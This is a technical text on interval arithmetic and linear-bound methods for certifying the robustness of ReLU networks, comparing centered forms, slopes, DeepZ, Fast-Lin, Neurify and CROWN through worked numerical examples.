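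The mean-value form also does poorly on wide inputs. For x(10 − x) on [−1, 9], the derivative lies in [−8, 12] and the mean-value form gives [−36, 84], with width 120. Plain intervals give [−11, 99], with width 110. Neumaier warns that every centered form usually overestimates a lot on wide boxes and may do worse there than plain interval evaluation. Oliveira's methods avoid doing worse by intersecting the two results, which adds little computation because the slope computation needs the interval evaluation anyway.

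Convergence faster than quadratic is hard in general. Methods with cubic convergence exist, but Neumaier cites a result by Kreinovich showing that achieving the required accuracy is NP-hard.

### The choice of center

The midpoint is the usual center but often not the best one. A result by Baumann from 1988 gives the best centers for the mean-value form, one for the lower bound and another for the upper bound. Let X = [a, b] and F′(X) = [p, q] with p < 0 < q. The lower bound is highest at

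c = (qa − pb) / (q − p).

At this point the two candidates for the smallest product, q(a − c) and p(b − c), are equal. Moving the center right raises f(c) by at most q per unit of distance but lowers the first candidate by exactly q. Moving it left raises f(c) by at most |p| per unit but lowers the second candidate by exactly |p|, so neither move can raise the lower bound. The upper bound is lowest when the center is at this point's reflection about the midpoint of the interval, (qb − pa) / (q − p).

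If the derivative enclosure contains no negative numbers, the best centers are the two ends of X. For x(10 − x) on [3, 5], where F′(X) = [0, 4], the center 3 gives the lower bound 21 and the center 5 gives the upper bound 25. Together they give the exact range, because the function never decreases on X. Neumaier calls a form with two centers bicentered and notes that it often gives the exact range of a polynomial on a narrow box away from stationary points. Oliveira suggests the same two centers for slopes.

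The forms are exact less often when the center is the midpoint. Alefeld (1984), in *The Centered Form and the Mean Value Form*, proves that for a nonconstant function, either form can give the true range only if the function takes its largest and smallest values at the ends of the interval and nowhere else. This condition is not sufficient. His example of an exact result is x³ − 3x² + 3x on [0.9, 1.1]. The function equals 1 + (x − 1)(x − 1)², so the centered form gives [0.999, 1.001], the true range.

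The proof for the centered form requires only a bounded factor h and no derivative, so it also covers |x|. On an interval around zero, however, |x| has its minimum inside the interval, so no centered form with the midpoint as center can give its exact range.

### The interval Jacobian of a ReLU network

On a region where no neuron changes between active and inactive, a ReLU network with two hidden layers has the Jacobian

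W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

The Wᵢ are the weight matrices. Each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron in its layer and a 0 for every inactive one. Over a whole box, an unstable neuron can be in either state, so its diagonal entry becomes the interval [0, 1]. Multiplying the matrices with interval arithmetic gives an interval Jacobian.

Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, compute such a matrix in two passes. A forward pass with interval arithmetic bounds the input of every neuron, and these bounds determine an enclosure of each activation function's derivative. A backward pass starts with the last weight matrix and multiplies by one diagonal matrix and one weight matrix at a time, back to the input. They prove the enclosure only for differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

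Slopes close this gap. For any two numbers x and c, ReLU(x) − ReLU(c) equals some number in [0, 1] times x − c. If the neuron is stable, the number is always 1 or always 0. Applying this to one layer after another gives

f(x) − f(c) = W₃ S₂ W₂ S₁ W₁ (x − c),

where each diagonal entry of S₁ and S₂ lies in the interval that the interval Jacobian uses. The mean-value form is therefore sound for ReLU networks, including at inputs where the derivative does not exist.

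The mean-value form also takes little computation. For a single score difference, the backward pass carries one row of intervals, so L layers of p neurons take about Lp² multiplications, as many as interval bounds. Its drawback is that it uses the intervals from the forward pass to determine which neurons count as unstable. A verifier could instead bound every neuron's input with its own mean-value form, but this would need a backward pass for each of the Lp neurons and raise the number of multiplications to the order of L²p³, as with zonotopes.

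The dependency problem now returns inside the derivative. Consider the earlier weight matrices with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1) for the first layer and (1, −2) and (1, 1) for the second, with zero biases, and put a ReLU after each output of the first layer. Let both inputs lie in [−1, 1], so that both hidden neurons are unstable, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be their derivatives. The first output has the partial derivatives

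2δ₁ − 2δ₂ and −δ₁ − 2δ₂,

which interval arithmetic encloses in [−2, 2] and [−3, 0]. The value −3 in the second entry requires δ₁ = δ₂ = 1, and then the first entry is 0. Interval arithmetic nevertheless adds the two extremes and gives the first output the range [−5, 5]. The second output gets [−4, 4].

The true ranges are [−3, 3] and [0, 3]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−4, 3] and [0, 5], and the mean-value form gives wider ranges than these for both outputs. The comparison stays the same on smaller boxes around zero because, with zero biases, all these ranges shrink in proportion to the box and both neurons remain unstable.

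Smooth activation functions avoid this. The derivative of tanh on [−0.1, 0.1] lies in [0.990, 1], while the enclosure for ReLU on the same interval is [0, 1]. Gründler and colleagues prove that the width of the interval Jacobian goes to zero with the box if the width of the activation function's derivative enclosure does. For tanh, the width of the Jacobian shrinks in proportion to the box, so the excess bound again shrinks quadratically. At the kink of ReLU, the width of H stays at 1, so the excess bound equals the width of the input.

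The bound is still useful when a robustness check is inconclusive. Its excess is at most the sum of each interval Jacobian entry's width times the width of the corresponding input, so the bound is exact if every entry is a single number.

### The two-neuron example with a derivative

For x in [−1, 1], both s and d are 0 at the center, x = 0. The derivative of h₁ = ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and that of h₂ = ReLU(−x) in [−1, 0]. Adding these intervals gives [−1, 1] for the derivative of s, and subtracting the second from the first gives [0, 2] for the derivative of d. The mean-value form therefore bounds s by [−1, 1] and d by [−2, 2].

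The bound for d is twice as wide as the true range. The derivative of d is always 1, because exactly one of the two neurons is active at any nonzero x. The interval Jacobian does not capture this dependence, so it also allows both neurons to be active, or neither. On [−r, r] the form gives [−2r, 2r] for d, so shrinking the box around zero does not reduce this factor of two.

Better centers and intersections recover a surprising amount. The following bounds include s + d, for which the backward pass first combines the output weights into (2, 0) and so gets the derivative enclosure [0, 2]:

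| Method | s | d | s + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 3] |
| DeepZ | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 2] |
| Mean-value form, center 0 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| Mean-value form, best centers | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |

For d and s + d, the derivative enclosure contains no negative numbers, so the best centers are −1 and 1 and the bounds are exact. For s, the best center is already 0, and intersecting the resulting [−1, 1] with the interval result [0, 2] makes the bounds exact as well. Best centers combined with plain intervals therefore give exact bounds for all three quantities, unlike zonotopes combined with intervals.

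This success depends on having one input and knowing the sign of the derivative. An image classifier has hundreds of inputs, and its partial derivatives mix positive and negative weights from many unstable neurons, so most of their enclosures will contain zero. When an enclosure is roughly symmetric, the best center is close to the midpoint.

### Slopes across a kink

The interval [0, 1] is the best enclosure for the derivative of an unstable ReLU, but the slopes from a fixed center can have a narrower range. Let c be the neuron's input at the center of the box, and let [l, u] be the neuron's input range, with l < 0 < u.

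If c > 0, the slope between c and any x ≥ 0 is 1. For x < 0 it is c/(c − x), which is smallest at x = l. The slopes therefore lie in

[c/(c − l), 1].

If c < 0, the slope is 0 for every x ≤ 0. For x > 0 it is x/(x − c), which is largest at x = u, so the slopes lie in

[0, u/(u − c)].

If c = 0, the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and the enclosure is again [0, 1].

For the range [−1, 3] with c = 1, the slope enclosure is [0.5, 1], half as wide as the derivative enclosure. When c is the midpoint, the slope enclosure narrows as the kink moves towards an end of the range. For example, if a tenth of the range is below zero, the slopes lie in [0.8, 1]. The derivative enclosure stays at [0, 1] until the neuron becomes stable, then jumps to a single number.

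Numerical analysts worked out such enclosures well before ReLU networks became common. *The automatic computation of second-order slope tuples for some nonsmooth functions* (Schnurr, 2008) builds on Ratz's slope rules for |x| and for the maximum of two functions. When the kink lies inside the range, the rule for |x| uses the slopes from the center to the two ends of the range. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, its slope is the average of 1 and the slope of |x|, which gives the formulas above.

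The rule for the maximum gives a worse result for the same function. If the ranges of the two arguments overlap, the rule returns the smallest interval that contains both slopes. For max(0, x) the slopes are 0 and 1, so the enclosure is [0, 1] regardless of the center. An automatic slope program would therefore give tighter bounds for a network whose ReLUs are written with absolute values than for one whose ReLUs are written with the maximum.

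When the center is exactly on the kink, every slope enclosure on a domain around it must contain the limiting slope interval, whatever rule produces the enclosure and however narrow the domain is. Muñoz and Kearfott defined this interval, which runs from the smallest to the largest limit of the slopes as x approaches the center. Schnurr gives [−1, 1] for |x| at zero, so for ReLU it is [0, 1].

The two-neuron network shows the effect of an off-center kink. Let x lie in [−0.5, 1.5], with center 0.5. The slope of h₁ lies in [0.5, 1], and the slope of h₂ lies in [−0.5, 0].

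| Method, x in [−0.5, 1.5] | s (true range [0, 1.5]) | d (true range [−0.5, 1.5]) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-value form | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, 2.5] |
| Slope form | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−1, 2] |
| DeepZ | [−0.25, 1.5] | [−0.875, 1.875] |

Slopes halve the excess for d and change nothing for s. DeepZ is still tighter for both outputs, although it encloses a single neuron less tightly. On the range [−1, 3] with c = 1, the lines through (1, 1) with slopes between 0.5 and 1 cover two triangles with total area 2, while DeepZ's parallelogram has area 3. The zonotope makes up for this in later layers because the error of its linear approximation keeps its own noise symbol and can cancel. A slope interval has no such symbol, and the interval matrix product treats each of its uses as independent.

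With several inputs, more computation can give sharper slopes. Oliveira adapts an idea of Hansen's and moves from the center to x one input at a time. Only the first input then varies when bounding the first partial derivative, two inputs vary for the second, and so on. In a ReLU network, many neurons that are unstable on the full box would be stable in the early steps. But Oliveira estimates that the slope version takes close to 2n function evaluations for n inputs, which is about 1,570 for an MNIST image.

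Schnurr also goes one order further, by adding a term with (x − c)². For ReLU with c > 0, his formula for |x| implies that

ReLU(x) lies in x + [0, 1/(4c)] · (x − c)².

The error is at most r²/(4c) for inputs within r of the center, so it shrinks quadratically with r if c stays fixed. But the constant 1/(4c) grows without limit as the center approaches the kink. It is 0.25 at c = 1 and 25 at c = 0.01.

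### When the box is small enough

Around almost any fixed input, the mean-value and affine forms of a ReLU network are exact, up to rounding, once the box is small enough. If no neuron's input is exactly zero at the center, every neuron keeps its state on such a box, so the entries of the interval Jacobian are single numbers. For a smooth function such as the polynomial x(10 − x), the excess of the midpoint form shrinks with the box but never reaches zero.

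This is consistent with the claim that kinks destroy quadratic convergence, because that claim uses Neumaier's definition of convergence order, which requires one constant for all boxes inside a reference box. Neumaier stresses that the midpoint must not be held fixed. A method that splits an input region produces boxes throughout it, including boxes whose midpoint lies on a kink or arbitrarily close to one. Over all these boxes, the excess on a ReLU network shrinks only in proportion to the width.

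How small a box has to be depends on the neuron nearest to its kink. A first-layer neuron with input z at the center and weights w₁, …, wₙ is stable for perturbations up to

|z| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The smallest such radius in the network limits the exact region. For illustration, suppose the stability radii of 1,000 neurons were distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The smallest would average about 0.001, and about 100 neurons would be unstable at a radius of 0.1.

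Robustness checks on images are usually far outside the exact region, so the region is of little use for verifying an image classifier on the full box. A threshold of ε = 0.1 means pixel intervals of width 0.2, and in Csendes's MNIST counts, thousands of images already led to unstable neurons at half that width. Larger networks have more neurons that can be near zero, and wider intervals in their deeper layers.

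It is more useful when the input has few dimensions and the method can split it into small boxes. Gründler and colleagues give a test for this case. If all corners of a box have the same pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole box has this pattern and the network is affine on it. This is because the inputs with a given pattern form a convex set, which contains the box if it contains the corners. The test does not use interval bounds, so it can recognise affine boxes on which interval arithmetic would report unstable neurons. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which means four in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and too many to check for an image.

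### Lipschitz bounds and certified norms

Derivative enclosures became established in neural network verification mainly as Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, and it is local if it holds only on a given box. Gründler and colleagues compute a local constant from the interval Jacobian by summing, for each output, the largest absolute value that each entry in its row can take.

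Suppose a score difference is 2 at the center, and the absolute values in its interval Jacobian over the box of radius 0.2 sum to 15. At radius 0.1 the difference is at least 2 − 15 · 0.1 = 0.5, so the classification is robust there. The same constant proves robustness for any radius below 2/15, or about 0.133. At radius 0.2 the lower bound is −1, which does not prove robustness. For a box with equal radii, the Lipschitz argument is the same calculation as the lower bound of the mean-value form centered at the midpoint.

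For the network with the two small weight matrices, multiplying a bound for each matrix gives a Lipschitz constant of 3 · 3 = 9 when perturbations are measured by their largest coordinate. The interval Jacobian, a local bound, lowers this to 5. The smallest valid constant is 4, because the gradient of the first output is (−2, −2) where only the second hidden neuron is active. Even this smallest constant would give bounds that are a third too wide for the first output, because no output moves more than 3 away from its value at the center. The steepest gradient does not apply all the way from the center to the edge.

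Fast-Lip, published together with Fast-Lin, bounds the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network by sorting neurons into active, inactive and unstable ones and bounding the gradient layer by layer. According to Gründler and colleagues, RecurJac refines this kind of bound recursively for each entry of the Jacobian. Shi and co-authors treat the chain rule as a network and propagate bounds through it, so they can use tighter tools than interval products. LipSDP instead estimates one constant for the whole input space with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices.

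In other applications the quantity to be bounded includes the derivative, so bounding only the outputs is not enough. For example, a physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation, and its error measure, the residual, contains the network's derivatives. Testing the residual at sample points can miss narrow peaks between them. The method ∂-CROWN bounds the largest residual over a whole region.

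Gründler and colleagues instead bound integrals that measure the average size of the network and its derivatives over a region. These are the Lebesgue and Sobolev norms used in the theory of differential equations. Their method, AdaQuad, divides the region into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to enclose the integrand on each box. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on a box's integral is the width of this enclosure times the box's volume.

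Each round of AdaQuad picks the boxes with the largest gaps until they make up a fraction θ of the total gap. It then splits each of them finely enough to reduce its gap to at most a fraction ρ. The total gap after one round is at most

1 − θ(1 − ρ)

times the previous one. With θ = ρ = 1/2 this factor is 0.75, so 30 rounds reduce the gap to less than 0.02 percent of its starting value. Cutting every chosen box in half along each axis doesn't guarantee such a factor. To know how finely to split, the method needs a Lipschitz constant, and the interval Jacobian supplies a local one that is usually much smaller than a global estimate.

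The guarantee covers ReLU networks when the integrand contains only function values. In that case AdaQuad can also integrate exactly on boxes that pass the corner test. Gründler and colleagues illustrate this with a random ReLU network of depth 5 and width 40 on a two-dimensional region, after 30 and 40 rounds of refinement. They experiment only in one and two dimensions, where such partitions are computationally feasible.

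For integrals that contain first derivatives, they assume a differentiable activation function such as tanh, and for second derivatives a twice differentiable one. With ReLU, the derivative enclosure on a box that contains a kink does not narrow as the box shrinks. This can affect an integral less than a range, because the boxes that contain a kink cover less of the region as the boxes get smaller. For example, if we split [−1, 1] into an odd number n of equal pieces, only the middle piece contains the kink of ReLU. The derivative enclosure on that piece remains [0, 1], so the upper and lower bounds on the integral of the derivative differ by the width of the piece, 2/n.

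## Symbolic intervals and separate lower and upper lines

Affine arithmetic gives each approximation error its own symbol, and centered forms put the whole error into an interval factor. Symbolic intervals instead describe every neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs alone, so the expressions do not grow as more neurons become unstable. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly refine this idea by bounding each neuron with one line from below and another from above. They choose between the two lines only after determining how later layers use the neuron.

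### Hansen's generalized intervals

Eldon Hansen proposed a generalized interval arithmetic in 1975, eighteen years before Comba and Stolfi's paper on affine arithmetic. It writes each input as a center plus a deviation ζᵢ in [−rᵢ, rᵢ], and every later quantity as

A₀ + A₁ζ₁ + … + Aₙζₙ,

where the coefficients A₀, …, Aₙ are intervals. Linear operations work coefficient by coefficient. A nonlinear operation puts its error into the interval coefficients, so it needs no new unknown, and a quantity never has more than n + 1 terms.

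In the earlier example, x(10 − x) for x in [3, 5], the factors are 4 + ζ and 6 − ζ, with ζ in [−1, 1]. Their product is 24 + 2ζ − ζ². The last term equals ζ times a number in [−1, 1], so we can absorb it into the coefficient of ζ and write 24 + [1, 3]ζ. Its range is [21, 27], the same as the slope form's result, and [1, 3] is the slope enclosure.

Keeping the size fixed can loosen the bounds, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of an interval coefficient as independent, even when they all stand for the same unknown number. For example, subtracting 24 + [1, 3]ζ from itself leaves [−2, 2]ζ instead of 0. Affine arithmetic gets 0 because it represents the error with a symbol, which cancels in the subtraction.

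An unstable ReLU with input z fits into this scheme in two ways. The first multiplies z by the interval [0, 1], which leads back to the mean-value form. The second uses DeepZ's line and puts its error into the constant term, which gives λz + [0, −λl]. If only the constant term is an interval, the expression describes two parallel lines, one below the neuron's value and one above. Several verifiers use such pairs of lines, and the later ones allow the two slopes to differ.

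### ReluVal's symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier built on interval arithmetic. For each neuron, ReluVal stores a lower and an upper linear expression in the network's inputs. The paper's introductory example is a tiny network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder, with the distance x in [4, 6] and the angle of approach y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20.

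Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] and [5, 11] for the hidden neurons and [0, 22] for the output, so it cannot prove the property. Both hidden neurons are active, so ReluVal keeps their expressions and subtracts them to get x + 2y for the output, which has range [6, 16].

In a linear layer, a positive weight multiplies a neuron's lower expression when computing a lower bound and its upper expression when computing an upper bound. A negative weight swaps the two. This step is exact as long as each neuron's lower and upper expressions are the same. They become different at an unstable neuron, where ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0. It also replaces the upper expression with its largest value on the box, unless the expression is positive on the whole box. In that case ReluVal keeps the upper expression, because it remains a valid upper bound after the ReLU.

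The constants discard the neuron's dependence on the inputs. In the two-neuron example, each hidden neuron gets the bounds 0 and 1, so the outputs get the plain interval results, [0, 2] for s and [−1, 1] for d. But Wang and colleagues show that the method's bounds always lie within the plain interval bounds, which is not true of zonotopes.

In the ReluVal paper's experiments, symbolic intervals reduced the overestimation of output bounds by 85.67 percent compared with plain intervals. ReluVal was also on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, a solver-based verifier, but this speedup reflects the whole system, which also splits the input into smaller boxes. More neurons are stable on smaller boxes, so ReluVal replaces symbolic bounds with constants less often.

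### Neurify's sloping bounds

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), by the same group, introduced Neurify, which replaced most of the constants with lines using a technique called symbolic linear relaxation. Neurify scaled to networks with more than 10,000 ReLUs.

For an unstable neuron, Neurify computes the ranges of the lower and upper expressions separately and uses a different line for each. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) calls these separate relaxations. Suppose the lower expression L has the range [−3, 1] and the upper expression U has the range [−1, 3]. A single chord over the whole range [−3, 3] would give the upper bound 0.5U + 1.5. Neurify instead takes the chord over [−1, 3], which gives 0.75U + 0.75. Both bounds equal 3 when U is 3, but when U is −1 the first is 1 and the second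 is 0. Neurify's bound is sound because ReLU never decreases. The neuron's input is at most U, so its output is at most ReLU(U), and the chord lies on or above ReLU(U).

In the two-neuron example, both expressions for h₁ start out as x, so Neurify bounds h₁ by 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. For h₂ the bounds are −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. The output ranges are the same as with DeepZ, [0, 1] for s and [−1.5, 1.5] for d.

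Neurify gives a looser upper bound than DeepZ in the next linear layer, which computes s + d. Neurify's upper expressions are 1 for s and x + 0.5 for d, and their sum reaches 2.5. DeepZ gets the exact bound, 2. Neurify's upper expression for s assumes that h₂ lies on its upper line, while the one for d assumes that h₂ lies on its lower line. Both assumptions cannot hold for the same input unless the lines meet there. The coefficient of h₂ in s + d is zero, but Neurify misses this cancellation because it has already replaced h₂ with expressions in x. Expressions in the inputs therefore solve the dependency problem for the inputs but not for the hidden neurons. Kern and colleagues trace the same effect through a small network with several hidden layers.

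### Fast-Lin and back-substitution

One way to avoid this loss is to keep the neurons as variables and eliminate them from the output towards the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use this procedure in Fast-Lin. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and λ = u/(u − l), Fast-Lin uses the bounds

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l).

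These two lines are the lower and upper edges of DeepZ's parallelogram.

The network with the small weight matrices shows how the elimination works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], its hidden neurons receive z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂, and its first output is h₁ − 2h₂. The ranges of z₁ and z₂ are [−3, 3] and [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable and λ is 0.5 for each. To bound the output from below, Fast-Lin looks at the sign of each neuron's coefficient. The coefficient of h₁ is positive, so Fast-Lin replaces h₁ with its lower line, 0.5z₁. The coefficient of h₂ is negative, so Fast-Lin replaces h₂ with its upper line, 0.5z₂ + 1. This gives

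h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ 0.5z₁ − z₂ − 2.

Next it substitutes the definitions of z₁ and z₂. The x₁ terms cancel and the right side becomes −1.5x₂ − 2, whose minimum on the box is −3.5. The true minimum is −3, and interval arithmetic gives −4.

A deeper network needs the same two steps for each layer. At every layer, the coefficients accumulated so far determine which line replaces each neuron. This procedure, called back-substitution, computes numerical bounds only when it reaches the inputs. The final step has a closed formula for boxes and for other input sets, such as those that limit the sum of the squared deviations.

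Each replacement requires the neuron's range [l, u], so Fast-Lin has to process the layers in order. It computes the first layer's ranges directly and then uses them to bound the second layer by back-substitution. Bounding the third layer requires the ranges of the first two, and so on. To find a robustness radius, Fast-Lin repeats the calculation for different values of ε in a binary search.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with linear programming on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. Linear programming certified an average radius of 0.0339 per pixel in 20.8 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin certified 0.0308 in 0.16 seconds. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest successful perturbation, measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes, to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network with n neurons.

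### Why Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the same bounds

Fast-Lin works backward with inequalities and DeepZ works forward with noise symbols, but their bounds coincide. To see this, write the output of an unstable neuron as

h = λz + δ, with δ in [0, −λl].

This is Fast-Lin's pair of lines. It is also DeepZ's form λz + μ + μη, since δ = μ(1 + η) covers the same interval as η varies over [−1, 1]. Stable neurons satisfy h = z or h = 0. Every neuron is therefore a linear function of the inputs and the δ values from earlier unstable neurons.

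These are ordinary linear equations, so the order of elimination does not affect the result. DeepZ starts at the input and substitutes each layer's equations into the next, while Fast-Lin starts at the output and substitutes them in the opposite order. In a network with three weight matrices, both methods get W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ as the coefficients of the inputs, where D₁ and D₂ contain the slopes. The coefficients of each δ agree for the same reason.

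The last step is also equivalent in DeepZ and Fast-Lin. For an upper bound, DeepZ adds the absolute values of the coefficients, which amounts to setting δ to the upper end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The first setting puts the neuron on its upper line, and the second puts it on its lower line. Fast-Lin uses the signs of the coefficients to make the same choices.

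This argument assumes that both methods use the same ranges [l, u] for the hidden neurons. They do if each computes these ranges itself, because both are exact on the first layer and the argument then applies to one layer after another. Only rounding can make a difference. In the example above, DeepZ's form for the first output is

−0.25 − 1.5ε₂ + 0.75η₁ − η₂,

with range [−3.5, 3], and its lower end is Fast-Lin's −3.5.

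This explains the equal precision in the 2018 experiments. DeepZ was also faster than Fast-Lin, and Singh and colleagues stress that zonotopes need no backward pass. The speed advantage probably depends on how many neurons are unstable. DeepZ's matrix has a column for each input and each unstable neuron, while plain back-substitution multiplies by every earlier weight matrix in full. If a fifth of the neurons are unstable, the ReLU errors add only a fifth of the columns they could, but this advantage disappears when all neurons are unstable. Differences between the two programs may also contribute, although DeepZ does extra work to stay sound under rounding and Fast-Lin does not.

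Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter's algorithm, derived from the dual of a linear program, computes its layer bounds by the same procedure as Fast-Lin for one particular choice of dual variables. Jordan and colleagues later matched DeepZ's boxes to Wong and Kolter's algorithm, so three groups had reached the same bounds from different starting points.

### Lines of different slope

A zonotope naturally gives a parallelogram, whose lower and upper lines have the same slope. Back-substitution uses one line at a time, so the slopes can differ. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) developed this into CROWN. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is still the chord, while the lower line is az for any slope a between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin is the special case a = λ.

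CROWN chooses a to minimise the area between the lower line and the graph of ReLU. This area is (1 − a)u²/2 to the right of zero and al²/2 to the left. The total is linear in a, so either a = 0 or a = 1 always gives the minimum. CROWN takes a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. According to Kern and colleagues, DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) uses the same two lines.

For the range [−1, 3], CROWN's rule picks a = 1, and the region between the two lines has area 2. DeepZ's parallelogram has area 3, and the smallest convex region around the graph has area 1.5. When the range is symmetric around zero, CROWN's region and DeepZ's parallelogram have the same area.

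On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified radii 19 to 21 percent larger than Fast-Lin's. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 26 percent. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, which is plausible because Fast-Lin's upper and lower bounds share input coefficients, whereas CROWN must compute two sets. CROWN also handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan, because it only needs a line above the activation function and a line below it.

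With parallel lines, the gap between them is constant, so a neuron equals a linear expression plus one unknown with a fixed range. With different slopes, the gap varies with z and there is no such equation. The method has to pick a line, and the right one depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient in the quantity being bounded. Back-substitution is needed because this sign is known only after combining all later layers. A forward method has to store both lines in terms of the inputs and can end up using both for the same neuron, as Neurify did with h₂ in s + d.

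The two-neuron example shows the effect of the slopes and of the direction:

| Method | s | d | s + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| ReluVal (constants) | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 3] |
| Neurify (parallel lines, forward) | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, 2.5] |
| Fast-Lin and DeepZ | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 2] |
| Lower slope 0, forward | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 2] |
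| Lower slope 0, back-substitution | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Lower slope 1, back-substitution | [0, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

With lower slope 0, the difference d = h₁ − h₂ is at least 0 − (−0.5x + 0.5), which is at least −1. The upper bound follows in the same way, so the bounds on d are exact. Back-substitution also gives exact bounds on s + d, because it first multiplies the last two weight matrices, which gives coefficients of 2 for h₁ and 0 for h₂. With lower slope 1, d is at least x − (−0.5x + 0.5) = 1.5x − 0.5, which can be as low as −2.

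Both neurons have the range [−1, 1], so the area criterion does not distinguish between the slopes. CROWN breaks the tie by choosing slope 1, which makes the range of d twice as wide as it should be. The area criterion can also produce worse bounds on a smaller box. For x in [−1, 0.9], it selects slope 0 for h₁, and the lower bound is 0. For x in [−0.8, 0.9], it selects slope 1, and the lower bound drops to −0.8. Kern and colleagues observe this when they split a box, and keep the bounds from the larger box wherever these are tighter.

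### Two routes to linear bounds

Some of these methods come directly from interval analysis. Wang and colleagues cite its textbooks, use its convergence theorems and describe their aim as reducing the dependency problem. Kern and colleagues cite Moore and an early text on affine arithmetic by Stolfi and de Figueiredo. DeepPoly comes from the group that developed AI2 and DeepZ. That group took its zonotopes from program analysis, and so indirectly from affine arithmetic.

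Fast-Lin appears to be an independent rediscovery. Weng and colleagues place it among solvers for mixed-integer programs, Lipschitz bounds and dual linear programs, and don't discuss interval analysis in their review of earlier work. In CROWN, which grew out of Fast-Lin, Zhang and colleagues mention zonotopes as recent work on proving robustness but don't use them. These separate origins may explain why researchers discovered Fast-Lin's equivalence with DeepZ in an experiment.

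### What each method costs

In a network with 784 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, interval bounds need about 2 million multiplications per layer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, represents forward symbolic intervals as two matrices per layer, each with one row per neuron, one column per input and a column for the constant. Multiplying both by the next weight matrix takes about 1.6 billion multiplications. Each of the nine layers after the first needs this many, so the total is about 14 billion.

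Back-substitution must go back to the input from every layer. Bounding the 1,000 neurons of layer k means multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix by k − 1 earlier matrices, and each product takes about a billion multiplications. The total over ten layers is about 45 billion, or twice that when the upper and lower bounds need separate coefficients. As with zonotopes, the count grows as L²p³ for L layers of p neurons, the complexity Zhang and colleagues state for CROWN.

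When the network has few inputs, however, a forward symbolic step can require less computation than back-substitution. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For these networks, a forward symbolic step takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with 125,000 for multiplying two 50-by-50 matrices in back-substitution.

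Most of the computation in back-substitution goes into finding the ranges of the hidden neurons. Bounding a single score difference then takes one row of coefficients and, in the larger example, about a million multiplications per layer. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues reduce the work on hidden neurons with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly first tries fast forward intervals and skips back-substitution where they suffice. For instance, if the interval already shows that a neuron is stable, GPUPoly can choose the neuron's lines without the exact range. Serre and colleagues report the same precision as DeepPoly and much shorter running times on most networks. The exception was networks trained against simulated attacks with projected gradient descent, on which GPUPoly took as long as DeepPoly.

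### Optimising the slopes

As with zonotopes, the best slope depends on the property. In the network with outputs h₁ − 2h₂ and h₁ + h₂, let a be the lower slope for h₁. The lower bound for the first output is

(2a − 1)x₁ − (a + 1)x₂ − 2,

minimised over the box. The result is −4 at a = 0, rises to −3.5 at a = 0.5 and falls to −5 at a = 1. CROWN's rule would choose a = 1 here, which is worse than plain intervals. For the second output the best slope is different. With a = 0 for both hidden neurons, its lower bound is exactly 0, while Fast-Lin's slopes give −1.5.

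α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, therefore treats the lower slopes as adjustable parameters, one α for each unstable neuron. It starts with some choice, computes the bound for the property and changes the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. The method can also optimise the slopes used for the ranges of hidden neurons. Narrower ranges then improve the upper lines as well, which have no free slope of their own.

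Optimised slopes cannot remove the whole error. In the example, the best lower bound for the first output is −3.5, while the true minimum is −3. This gap comes from replacing h₂ with its upper line, the chord. The chord is the lowest line above the graph of ReLU, so no other upper line can reduce the gap. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, for example, h₂ is 1.5 but the chord gives an upper bound of 1.75.

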